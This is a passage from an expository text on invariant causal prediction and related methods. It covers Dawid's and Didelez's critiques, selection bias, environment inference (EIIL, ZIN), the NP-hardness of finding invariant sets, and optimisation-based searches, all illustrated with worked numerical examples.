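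Causal structure, as well as coefficients, may differ between subsets of the data. Commenting on the ICP paper in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2016) suggested "a softer approach" that would allow for this in some problems. For example, one protein might influence another in some cells but not in others. The protein-signalling data, in which ICP found so little, seem a natural place to try this. But ICP's guarantee against false causes depends on the target having the same equation in every environment, so a softer method would need a different guarantee. Oates and colleagues also found ICP's caution "very appealing", because causal discoveries are so hard to check on the data at hand.

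The main objection to hierarchical modelling is that it extrapolates only to environments drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* lists among its assumptions that the coefficients come from a common distribution. If a new scanner reversed the relation in the fourth hospital, making its coefficient −1, that value would be about four standard deviations from the prediction of the model above. A modeller can let $\mu$ depend on the type of scanner, but that helps only with types already in the data. Anchor regression is at least designed for shifts larger than any observed, provided they are in the same directions as the observed ones.

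### Learning from the new environment

Before a new hospital has reported any outcomes, its $w_e$ is zero, so the hierarchical model can only use the average coefficient. Each diagnosed patient then increases the weight on the hospital's own data.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, apply this to nine intensive-care databases with 400,000 patients. Bühlmann is one of the authors. They first fit anchor regression to the other hospitals and then choose the coefficients that minimise

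$$\sum_{i \in \text{new hospital}} (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \beta - \hat\beta_{\text{source}} \rVert^2,$$

so that the model moves away from the imported coefficients only as far as local patients justify. Local patients also help with a problem that Bühlmann had left open, since cross-validation on them can select $\gamma$ along with $\alpha$.

With very few local patients, the imported model works best unchanged. With more, the adjusted model works best, and eventually a model trained only on local data is as good or better. For five of the databases, the outside data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For a Chinese children's hospital, they were only as useful as about 100 local patients when the task was to predict lactate or creatinine.

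Diagnoses take time, and *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to adapt a model without them. Suppose that in every clinic, 75% of patients with a positive blood test are ill, compared with 25% of other patients. Half the patients take a certain drug. The relationship between drug use and the disease depends on local prescribing, so an invariant model ignores drug use. In a new clinic with no diagnoses yet, half the patients test positive, including 30% of those on the drug and 70% of the others.

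The method treats the stable test as a source of provisional labels with known error rates. In this clinic the test is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. If a share $p$ of drug users is ill, then $0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.30$, so $p$ is 10%. The same sum for the other patients gives 90%. In general, if a share $q$ of a group has a positive provisional label, and those labels are right for a share $\epsilon_1$ of ill patients and $\epsilon_0$ of healthy ones,

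$$p = \frac{q + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Drug use now classifies 90% of patients correctly, which is better than the test used to learn what drug use indicates. The method then combines the two by multiplying their odds. A drug user with a positive test has odds of illness of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or a 25% chance of being ill.

On Colored MNIST, this procedure raised accuracy in the test environment from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled images from that environment. The procedure needs a stable predictor to start from, so it builds on invariance rather than competing with it. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, instead adapt a model by using unlabelled chest X-rays from a new site to estimate how often the disease occurs in each sex there. Their adapted model beat invariant ones whenever sex and disease were clearly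 correlated at the new site, in either direction. This method would not help if a new scanner changed the images themselves.

All of these methods need data from the new environment, so they can't help the first patients there. Adapting without labels also depends on a condition that unlabelled data can't confirm. In the clinic, the calculation assumes that drug use is unrelated to the test result among ill patients and among healthy ones. Suppose the drug lowers the reading. Half of the drug users and half of the other patients are ill, but the test is positive for 50% of ill users and 10% of healthy users, compared with 100% and 40% of the others. The clinic would again see positive rates of 30% among users and 70% among the others, and the test would be just as reliable overall. The adapted model would still estimate that most drug users are healthy, and its accuracy would be 50%, against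 75% for the test alone.

Some violations do less damage. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that adaptation raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% in one simulation that broke the condition. To check which case it was in, a clinic could diagnose ten people who take the drug. On average, five of them would be ill if the drug lowers the reading, and one if it doesn't.

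## Whether invariance in the data at hand shows causes or lasting stability

A clinic that can diagnose ten local patients can check whether a relation still holds there. Until it does, it knows only that the relation held where someone collected data. People draw two conclusions from this. One is that the predictors cause the target, so that changing them would change it. The other is that the relation will also hold in the next environment. Neither implies the other. In the anchor regression example, the slope of 3 was stable under every shift of the hidden variable but was not the causal effect. And a causal relation can stop holding, for example when a committee redefines diabetes.

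### Two regimes and a third

Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, made this point in 2016 using Peters and colleagues' own example, which has a target $Y$ and four predictors. $X_2$ and $X_4$ are the direct causes of $Y$, while $X_5$ influences $Y$ only through $X_4$ ($X_3$ plays no part in the argument). In the first regime nobody intervenes, and in the second someone intervenes on $X_2$ and $X_3$. The distribution of $Y$ given $\{X_2, X_4\}$ is the same in both regimes, and so is the distribution of $Y$ given $\{X_2, X_5\}$. In a third regime someone will intervene on $X_4$, and then only the distribution given $\{X_2, X_4\}$ is sure to stay the same. An analyst with data from only the first two regimes cannot tell which of the two distributions that will be.

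Some numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose that $X_5$ has variance 1 and that

$$X_4 \leftarrow X_5 + N_4, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_2 + X_4 + N,$$

where both noise terms have variance 1. Now take a rival system in which $X_4$ is an effect of $Y$:

$$Y \leftarrow X_2 + X_5 + N', \qquad X_4 \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}(X_5 + Y - X_2) + M,$$

where $N'$ has variance 2 and $M$ has variance 1/2. If $X_5$ and the noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of $X_2$, the two systems produce exactly the same joint distribution of these four variables, however $X_2$ varies. No amount of data from the first two regimes can distinguish them.

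Suppose the third regime gives $X_4$ random values that are unrelated to anything else but have its usual variance of 2. The table shows the mean squared error of three prediction rules.

| Rule | Regimes 1 and 2 | Regime 3, if X₄ causes Y | Regime 3, if Y causes X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ + X₄ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| X₂ + X₅ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| X₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

ICP works well here as a test for causes. All three sets pass, so ICP outputs the variable they share, $X_2$, which is a direct cause in both systems. A forecaster who wants the most accurate invariant set chooses $X_2 + X_4$, but whether that is a good choice depends on a regime that nobody has observed.

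The rival system's coefficients happen to make $Y$ independent of $X_5$ given $X_2$ and $X_4$, although the graph does not imply this. Assuming faithfulness would rule the system out, but ICP is attractive because it does not require that assumption. Dawid's own objection goes further, because he does not assume that the graph for the old regimes is informative about the new one. He thinks that expecting an invariance to persist in an entirely new regime requires very strong additional assumptions, and he asked what these should be and how anyone could justify them.

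Vanessa Didelez objected that the paper called $S^*$ the "true causal predictors" but defined it as a set that is invariant across the environments at hand, so it depended on which data were available. She would start from a future decision and ask which of the variables that someone can manipulate would be most effective in steering $Y$, as judged by an ideal experiment such as randomising all of them. She would then ask whether the actual experiments can help to find that set.

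Didelez's definition also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose $X_2$ affects $Y$ only through an unmeasured variable, and ICP selects $X_2$. Peters and colleagues treat $X_2$ as an indirect cause, selected because their model omits a variable. Didelez considers $X_2$ a meaningful answer if nobody can or wants to manipulate the unmeasured variable.

### What the restated theorem promises

The authors accepted that their exposition was "perhaps confusing" and restated the theorem. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the observed environments and $\mathcal{F}$ any larger collection that includes them. Then

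$$P\big(\hat S(\mathcal{E}) \subseteq S^*\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{F} \supseteq \mathcal{E} \text{ and every } S^* \text{ invariant across } \mathcal{F}.$$

The old proof still works, because a set invariant across the larger collection is also invariant across the smaller one. In Dawid's example, adding the third regime makes $\{X_2, X_4\}$ the set of interest. Other future regimes could make it $\{X_2, X_5\}$ or all three variables, and the guarantee holds in each case.

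This is a real improvement, but Dawid's main point still holds. The theorem applies to future environments in which some set remains invariant, and it gives no reason to believe that a particular future environment is one of them. Any such reason has to come from knowledge of the system.

The guarantee also ensures only that the variables in the output belong to a stable set, and part of a stable set need not be stable. If the third regime fixed $X_4$ at 5 instead of randomising it, and $X_4$ is a cause, the error from using $X_2$ alone would rise from 3 to 26. Peters and colleagues recommend the restated result for prediction in new and possibly adversarial environments, but it offers protection there only if ICP has found the whole stable set.

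Patel works out the conditions the observed environments must meet for that to happen. They must leave the target's own equation unchanged, and the relation between the target and a set of variables must differ between some pair of environments whenever the set omits a direct cause or includes an effect of the target. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the target's direct or indirect effects. There are usually several such sets even under these ideal conditions, because adding a variable that is neither a direct cause nor an effect leaves a set invariant. The smallest contains only the direct causes.

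The two conditions can fail separately, and the failures lead to different errors. Dawid's example violates the condition on omitted causes because leaving out $X_4$ makes no visible difference, so ICP misses a cause. ICP can also miss causes when a target's response levels off, because a large shift in one cause may push the target into a range where the others no longer matter. If the condition on effects fails, ICP's output is still correct, but a forecaster who picks the most accurate invariant set may include an effect that becomes unreliable later.

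### When ICP returns nothing and when it names a false cause

A researcher can recover from an empty answer more easily than from a false one. In their comment on the paper, Zhao and colleagues listed what ICP does when various assumptions fail. The table follows their list and adds selective recording, which other commentators raised.

| What goes wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The environment acts on the target, or on an unmeasured cause of it | no causes named |
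| The model omits a confounder | no causes named, or an indirect cause |
| The relation is not linear, or the noise is uneven | no causes named |
| There are too few cases | no causes named |
| The interventions are too few or too weak | disputed |
| The model assumes the wrong noise distribution | false causes |
| Cases enter the data selectively | false causes |

Zhao and colleagues had seen the method select false causes in an experiment with too few interventions. Peters and colleagues replied that this was probably an unrepresentative draw, since the theorem does not require strong interventions. Their reasoning holds, because weak interventions let more sets of variables pass the invariance test, and the method reports only the variables found in every passing set, so its output can only shrink.

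For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the row on noise is incomplete. They blame a loss of power, but lower power also lets more sets pass. A false cause appears when the test wrongly rejects the true set while some other set passes. This is a realistic danger with flexible tests. Patel tried two natural designs that should have rejected a truly invariant relation 5% of the time but rejected it 49% and 100% of the time.

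Selective recording is worse, because the data can satisfy the invariance assumption perfectly. Thomas Richardson and James Robins raised this problem, as did Wang, Chen and Shojaie. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two cities have disease $Y$. An unrelated disease $X$ affects 10% of people in one city and 50% in the other. Each city's hospital admits everyone who has at least one of the diseases, and a researcher sees only hospital records. Among patients with $X$, 10% also have $Y$. All patients without $X$ have $Y$, because otherwise they would not be in hospital. These figures are the same in both cities, so the set $\{X\}$ passes. The share of all patients who have $Y$ is 53% in one hospital and 18% in the other, so the empty set fails. ICP therefore selects $X$ as a cause of $Y$, apparently a protective one, although giving people $X$ would not protect anyone from $Y$.

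The authors admitted that the method can go wrong in this way but defended its predictions. If the same selection operates in every future environment, predictions from $X$ remain valid, and in that sense the false selection is "unproblematic". The predictions can fail when someone intervenes on $X$ in a way that did not occur in the data. In the example, a third hospital with the same admission rule can safely use $X$ to predict $Y$. If it starts admitting everyone, 10% of patients will have $Y$ whether or not they have $X$, so the relation disappears. Wang and colleagues point out that some older methods, which search for a whole causal graph, can allow for selection if the researcher assumes faithfulness.

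Hidden confounders do less harm, because ICP still selects only direct or indirect causes when they are present. Richardson and Robins noted that this holds even without faithfulness if the environment precedes all the other variables and some set of variables separates it from the target.

Peters and colleagues also describe an extension that can find causes where ordinary ICP returns nothing. In the earlier anchor regression system, $X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, with $H$ hidden, $A = 1$ and $A = -1$ can be treated as two environments. The regression of $Y$ on $X$ has slope 2 in both, but the intercepts differ, so ICP rejects $\{X\}$. It also rejects the empty set. The extension looks for a coefficient $b$ that gives $Y - bX$ the same distribution in both environments, without requiring $Y - bX$ to be independent of $X$. The mean of $Y -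 bX$ is $(1-b)A$, so only the causal effect, $b = 1$, qualifies.

This keeps the guarantee against false causes as long as the environment affects neither the hidden variable nor the target directly. But ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients, and the computation needed to search a grid of values grows exponentially with the number of predictors. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) identifies particular arrangements of hidden variables in which invariance tests can still recover the direct causes.

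An environment that acts on the target normally leaves no set of predictors invariant, so ICP returns no causes. If a researcher thinks this happened in at most $V$ environments but does not know which, the 2016 paper suggests accepting any set that is invariant across all but $V$ of them. But if one of the predictors is nearly a copy of the target, ICP can return a false cause instead of none. For example, a disease may be more common at some hospitals for reasons nobody recorded, and the predictors may include a billing code that doctors enter whenever they diagnose it. Once the code is known, the hospital gives no further information about the disease. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain the code, so ICP returns the code as a cause of the disease.

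### Dividing the data

Wu and colleagues assume that the design of a study fixes its environments. Much data doesn't come from such a study, so the researcher has to choose how to divide it. The 2016 rule against dividing data by an effect of the target follows from the structural causal model, because once the target's direct causes are known, only variables that the target influences can carry further information about it.

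The toxin example shows what happens when an analyst breaks the rule. Suppose the analyst splits one town's data at the median laboratory reading. The best prediction of severity from the reading is the same line in both halves, because the reading alone determines the half. Exposure alone fails, because patients with high readings are sicker than patients with the same exposure and low readings, and the empty set fails too. Only sets that contain the reading pass, so ICP selects the reading, which is an effect, and omits exposure, which is the cause.

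Guerrero Santillan (2023), in *A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning*, proposes a method that creates environments automatically and is open to this error. For each predictor, a decision tree finds the thresholds at which the target changes most, and the ranges between thresholds become the environments. The method then runs ICP and keeps a predictor only if it passes in its own environments. But once a predictor's exact value is known, the range it falls in adds no information about the target. Any variable correlated with the target can therefore pass if the model has the right shape. Guerrero Santillan reports that the method found every true cause in three simulated data sets, with at most 4% false discoveries, but concedes that it cannot determine the direction of a causal relation, which is most of what ICP was meant to establish.

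### The education study

The 2016 paper's example of dividing observational data uses records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The target is whether a pupil later earned at least a bachelor's degree, and the 13 recorded attributes include sex, ethnicity, test scores, family income and the parents' education. Peters and colleagues split the pupils at the median distance from the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. They reasoned that distance cannot be an effect of the degree, because where a pupil lives comes before it.

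Of the 8,192 possible sets of the thirteen attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. The empty set failed because pupils near a college were more likely to get a degree. Only two attributes had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

The economists Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton doubted that splitting the data by distance to a college was valid. Labour economists have long used distance as an instrument because they think it affects whether people attend college, while the paper assumed that it had no direct effect. They also thought that the choice of home coming first was not enough to justify the split, because parents who value education may choose to live near a college. If living nearby itself raises the graduation rate by two points, a set of variables with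 all the true causes leaves those two points unexplained and may fail the invariance test, while a set that happens to account for them would pass. A set can pass by accident more easily because the paper's suggested test for a yes-or-no target compares only the average residual in the two groups.

They also asked whether causality is relative to the definition of an environment if another cut-off selects different predictors. The reply was that some splits are more informative than others. That is a good answer for valid splits. If one split reveals the test score and another the father's education, both results can be right, because each is a subset of the same direct causes. The choice of split affects only what a researcher can discover about those causes. The reply doesn't help if a split is invalid, and Bhattacharya and Linton had given reasons to think that this one was.

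Others objected that the study had revealed little new. Peng Ding and Avi Feller expected all 13 attributes to influence graduation, and saw little gain in confirming two of them. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, challenged researchers in causal discovery to find an application in the social sciences whose results were new and "neither trivial nor absurd". He argued that methods that favour sparse graphs are at a disadvantage in the social sciences because nearly everything in social life influences everything else.

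This weakens ICP's main selling point, its protection against naming false causes. If all 13 attributes are causes, a procedure that picked attributes at random would never name a false one. The size of the effects is what matters in such a setting, and with 1,565 surviving sets the intervals are wide. Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens noticed that a single accepted set seemed to pull several coefficients close to zero, enough to make attributes such as low income insignificant. Peters and colleagues welcomed VanderWeele's challenge but could not say whether the data were too poor, the questions were badly posed, or the subject held nothing interesting to find.

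Economists have long looked for good ways to split data into environments, which they call natural experiments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, a 2026 paper on causal graphs, takes this approach, treating a base environment as the control group and each additional one as a treatment group. It proves that two additional environments are enough to identify the whole causal graph if the graph has no loops and each equation can be inverted to recover its noise. The equations must stay the same while the distributions of the noise change, so the researcher still has to argue that the natural experiment did not change the mechanisms.

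### Inferring environments without labels

A collection of photographs may have no record of where each was taken, or privacy rules may forbid using that record. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a three-step method, EIIL, for inferring the environments from the photographs and their labels.

1. Train an ordinary classifier by ERM and keep it fixed as a reference.
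2. Divide the training examples into two environments so as to make the reference classifier violate invariance as much as possible, as measured by the IRM penalty.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

EIIL is based on the assumption that a model trained with ERM has probably learned the wrong thing. In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can rely on the background. EIIL puts most of the typical pictures in one environment and most of the exceptions in the other. The background then predicts the bird in opposite ways in the two environments, so a model trained for invariance has to ignore it. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 18% higher than with ERM.

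On Colored MNIST, where ERM relies on colour, the ideal division separates the images whose colour matches the label from the rest. Colour then matches the label in 100% of one environment and 0% of the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the original environments. The digit still matches the label in 75% of each new environment.

This success depends on the reference classifier having learned the unstable feature, as Creager and colleagues say. Their theory assumes a reference that relies only on that feature. The method also uses the target to divide the data, which the 2016 rule forbids. In its simplest version, it takes examples that get the same score from the reference and splits them by label. This does no harm on Colored MNIST, because the digit happens to be equally reliable in both groups.

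In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can do this in general. Their example has two features, shape and colour, and two environments of equal size. The table gives the share of images in which each feature matches the label.

| Process | Shape, env. 1 and 2 | Colour, env. 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| shape is stable | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| colour is stable | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

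Under either process, shape matches the label in 75% of the pooled images and colour in 85%. Both features match in 63.75% of images, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. Because the pooled data are identical, an algorithm given only inputs and labels must give the same answer for both processes, and that answer is wrong for one of them. The environment labels show which feature's reliability changes. The general theorem states that such a rival process exists for any pooled distribution with unstable features that carry information about the label.

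Lin and colleagues then built both versions with coloured digits and tested the models on data where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable (%) | Test accuracy, colour stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the stable feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

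Colour is the better predictor in both pooled data sets, so ERM relies on it in both and EIIL learns to ignore it in both. EIIL follows the rule of thumb that the features most useful to ERM are suspect. This is often a good guess for photographs, but it is an assumption about the world that cannot be derived from the data.

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, a 2023 paper on environment inference, describes another approach, heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), which alternates between clustering the data into environments and learning an invariant predictor. HRM relies on a different assumption, that the unstable features differ more between clusters than the causal ones do.

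Lin and colleagues propose using extra information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. Their method uses only this information to divide the examples into environments, and it learns the division that most exposes unstable features. Under some technical assumptions, it finds the stable features if two conditions hold, and both are necessary. The first is that no division based on the extra information makes the stable features look unstable. The second is that for every unstable feature, some division reveals its instability. The extra information therefore cannot be a direct cause or direct effect of the target. This requirement is close to the 2016 rule, and checking it also takes some knowledge of the causal structure.

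Both conditions matter in practice. In one experiment, the method had to recognise smiling faces without gender labels, in a data set where smiling was correlated with gender. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% when it could use one other attribute, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% when it could use seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Another experiment trained the method to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested it in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the extra information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that climate itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% with no extra information, so its guess was good in this case.

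Later methods still infer environments and rely on assumptions of their own. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification*, a 2025 method for classifying networks, infers environments with K-means clustering, which groups similar examples. It splits each network's features into stable and environmental ones, combines the stable features of one network with the environmental features of the others, and trains the classifier to give the same answer for every combination. This training helps only if the method has split the features correctly.

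The counterexample of Lin and colleagues concerns separate pairs of inputs and labels. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, a 2025 paper on systems that change over time, uses recorded sequences, which are better suited to inferring environments. If conditions stay the same throughout a sequence, its early part is evidence about the environment in which the rest took place. The paper's method, DynaInfer, uses the prediction errors of its current neural networks to assign each sequence to an environment, retrains the networks on the new assignments, and repeats. In some experiments, this worked better than assigning environments by hand.

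## Whether invariant models can be found in practice

Even when the environments are well chosen and none of them changes the target equation, an analyst still has to find which sets of predictors are invariant. There may be too many sets to test, or too little data to tell the invariant ones from the rest.

### The number of sets

Each additional predictor doubles the number of sets. The 13 attributes in the education study give 8,192 sets, and 30 predictors give about a billion. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, report that methods that search every set, including ICP, took over half an hour with 25 predictors. At that rate, 30 predictors would take at least 16 hours and 40 would take nearly two years.

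ICP can sometimes stop early. If the empty set passes, or if two accepted sets have no member in common, the output is empty regardless of the other tests. But identifying a cause requires testing every set. Peters and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the size of the sets. If at most three of ten candidates are causes, for example, only 176 sets need testing. They also suggest first running a lasso or similar regression on the pooled data and keeping only the predictors it selects. If this screening keeps every direct cause with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the probability that ICP's output contains no false cause is still at least $1-2\alpha$.

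That condition is demanding because the screening selects the predictors most useful in the pooled data. Suppose ten laboratories measure the severity of a disease very precisely. Their readings predict severity much better than exposure does, so a screen that keeps ten predictors may drop exposure and perhaps leave no invariant set. Wu and colleagues saw such failures in simulations with 450 predictors, where methods that used a lasso to choose ten candidates almost never recovered the exact invariant set, even with 40 environments.

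### A proof that the search is hard

Gu and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the search. They considered two environments and assumed that the modeller knows all the variances and covariances exactly, as if from unlimited data. They proved that even then it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of predictors has the same least-squares coefficients, not all zero, in both environments. An algorithm that always solved this problem in time polynomial in the number of predictors would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

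The proof translates 3SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT formula has $k$ clauses, each joining three true-or-false conditions with "or", and the task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. Seven of the eight ways to assign true or false to the three conditions in a clause satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each of these seven assignments in each clause, plus one extra, for a total of $d = 7k+1$.

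In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with the target. Every coefficient is therefore 1, whichever set of predictors the modeller chooses. A set is invariant only if its coefficients are all 1 in the second environment too.

In the second environment, each predictor has variance $5d$. Two ordinary predictors have covariance 1 if they conflict, meaning that they belong to the same clause or give some variable opposite values, and 0 otherwise. The extra predictor has covariance 1/2 with all the others. The covariance with the target is $5d + 1/2$ for an ordinary predictor and $5d + k/2$ for the extra one. With all coefficients equal to 1, the least-squares equation for an ordinary predictor in the set is

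$$5d + (\text{conflicts with others in the set}) + \tfrac12[\text{extra predictor in the set}] = 5d + \tfrac12.$$

This holds only if the extra predictor is in the set and there are no conflicts. The equation for the extra predictor then requires the set to contain exactly $k$ ordinary predictors, so it has one per clause. These sets correspond one-to-one with satisfying assignments. For a single clause with three different variables, there are eight predictors and seven invariant sets.

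The problem remains hard even if it is known to have at most one solution, if the covariance matrices are sparse, or if the modeller wants full distributional invariance, as in ICP. Finding coefficients that are merely close to an invariant solution is also hard. This is worse than in ordinary variable selection, where finding the best small set is also hard but the lasso still predicts reasonably well.

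However, the theorem is about the worst case. Nothing suggests that hospital records or gene data resemble an encoded logic puzzle, and an algorithm can work well on such data if it can use their structure.

### Paying for a partial search

Gu and colleagues' own method exploits one such structure. After scaling the predictors to have variance 1 in the pooled data, it minimises

$$\tfrac12(\text{average squared error}) + \gamma \sum_j w_k(j)\,|b_j|.$$

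To find the weight $w_k(j)$, the method considers every set of at most $k$ predictors that includes $j$. For each set it measures how much the best predictions differ between environments, and it keeps the smallest value. A predictor that belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ predictors therefore has weight zero and incurs no penalty.

With $k = 1$ in the toxin example, exposure has weight zero and the laboratory reading has a nonzero weight. In the original units, the coefficient of the reading is $\tfrac27(1 - \gamma/3.46)$. As $\gamma$ increases, this coefficient falls from its value in the pooled fit to zero at $\gamma = 3.46$, while the coefficient of exposure rises from 5/7 to 1. Fitting with an intermediate $\gamma$ also guards against the worst case when each predictor's covariance with the target can change by up to $\gamma w_k(j)$, which allows for larger changes where the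 data already show instability.

For a large enough $\gamma$, the method provably returns the causal coefficients if every direct cause belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ predictors and every set containing an unstable predictor varies between environments. The first condition can easily fail. If the correlation between two causes differs between hospitals, neither cause alone has a stable relation to the target, so $k$ must be at least 2. If $k$ is as large as the number of causes, the condition always holds, but the amount of computation can again become exponential.

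Gu and colleagues used $k = 2$ to predict the daily returns of two property stocks from 199 predictors, which requires checking 19,900 sets. In the worst of four later periods, the method explained on average 13% of the variation in one stock and 5% in the other. These gains are small, but anchor regression did worse than always predicting zero for both stocks, and none of the three other methods did better than predicting zero for both.

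### Searching by optimisation

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* puts the invariance condition into the objective. Write $r$ for the prediction error. The method minimises

$$\text{average squared error} + \gamma \sum_{j:\,b_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \big(\mathbb{E}_e[r X_j]\big)^2,$$

up to the weights on the environments. If a regression is the best one in an environment, its errors there are uncorrelated with the predictors it uses. In the toxin example, the errors of the pooled fit have covariance 3/7 with the reading in the first town and −3/7 in the second. Least squares requires only that these cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty squares them first. Exposure alone incurs no penalty, because its errors are correlated only with the reading, which it does not use.

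The condition $b_j \neq 0$ also makes the computation hard, because it again requires deciding which predictors to include. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* proves that, under a nearly minimal condition on how much the environments differ, the exact minimiser estimates the causal coefficients as efficiently as ordinary regression estimates its own coefficients. But finding the exact minimiser takes an exhaustive search. Gu and colleagues' faster method needs a stronger condition, as *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* points out.

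*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) extends the idea to nonlinear relations. One neural network predicts the target from a selected set of variables. For each environment, another network is trained to predict the first network's errors from the same variables. If it can, the first network is not the best predictor in that environment, and the method penalizes it. The method replaces each yes-or-no choice about including a variable with a random quantity that gradient descent can adjust. This works well in practice, but the statistical guarantee covers only the exact solution, which gradient descent may not find.

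Wang, Hu and colleagues do prove a guarantee for gradient descent. Like one version of risk extrapolation, their method minimises the largest weighted sum of the environments' errors, here with weights as low as $-\gamma$. They assume a linear system in which each environment only adds its own noise or shifts to the predictors. They prove that if the environments differ enough, every point where gradient descent could settle is a global optimum that recovers the causal model. Two environments can be enough for any number of predictors, and the result allows hidden confounders. The toxin example fits these assumptions, and its coefficient for the reading is $1/(5 + 3\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows.

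This does not contradict the hardness theorem, which allows any pair of covariance matrices. But the assumption about additive changes is essential. Suppose instead that the two towns are identical except that the second laboratory's machine doubles its response to the disease, so that $X_2 \leftarrow 2Y + M$, with all noise variances equal to 1. The rule $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ has an error of 0.5 in both towns, against 1 for exposure alone. A method that selects the lowest error among rules with equal error in both towns would choose that rule, although it depends on the machine. With enough data, ICP would reject the pair of predictors, because their best coefficients change from (0.5, 0.5) in the first town to (0.2, 0.4) in the second.

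Wu and colleagues compare one regression $g$ fitted to all the environments with separate regressions $p_e$ for each of them. The probability of a set $S$ given the data is proportional to

$$P(S)\prod_e\prod_i \frac{g(y_{ei}\mid x_{ei,S})}{p_e(y_{ei}\mid x_{ei,S})}.$$

The two kinds of regression agree for an invariant set and the product stays near 1, while for any other set it shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. For the pair of predictors in the toxin example, the product's logarithm falls by about 0.06 per patient, so data from 100 patients typically favour exposure alone by several hundred to one.

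Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of the true set goes to 1 if it is the only invariant set. Computing the probabilities exactly still requires going through every set, so for large problems they give each predictor its own probability of inclusion and adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent. They have no proof for this approximation, but it recovered the exact set in nearly all the simulations with 450 predictors once there were enough environments. On the yeast data it made 371 correct predictions, compared with 67 for ICP with screening.

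The most recent approach is designed to shorten the search, though it may still take exponential time. In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) score each set of predictors by how far its regression coefficients and errors differ between environments. Their algorithm repeatedly divides the sets into those that include a given predictor and those that exclude it. It discards a group when a lower bound shows that no set in the group can beat the best one found so far. If the user stops it early, it still reports how far its answer could be from the optimum.

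They add the score to the prediction error to estimate the full set of causes, which works if the environments differ enough. To find some of the causes without that condition, they take the lowest score among all the sets that exclude a given predictor. If even that score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant set must contain the predictor, so it is a direct cause. In large samples, this test controls the rate of false discoveries.

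### When every set passes

A faster search doesn't help if the data cannot distinguish the sets. A test may fail to reject invariance because there are too few cases. The table gives approximate probabilities of rejecting each non-invariant set in the toxin example. The first three columns of results are for ICP's fast test at the 5% level, with its corrections for multiple comparisons. This test compares the residuals of a pooled fit. The last column is for a likelihood-ratio test that fits each town separately and compares the coefficients and residual variances.

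| Patients per town | No predictors | Reading alone | Both predictors | Both, towns fitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 50% | 4% | 38% |
| 50 | 75% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99% | 22% | 99% |
| 200 | over 99% | over 99% | 48% | over 99% |
| 400 | over 99% | over 99% | 83% | over 99% |

With 50 patients per town, the pair of predictors passes the fast test about 90% of the time. This does little harm to someone using ICP to look for causes, but a forecaster who chooses the most accurate accepted set will usually end up with the ordinary pooled regression, which will appear stable because it passed the test.

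It would be better to report how large a violation of invariance the data cannot rule out. If the residual variances of the pooled fit differ between environments by a factor of 1.4 in a sample of that size, the 95% interval for the true factor runs from about 0.8 to 2.5, which is too wide to count as evidence of invariance.

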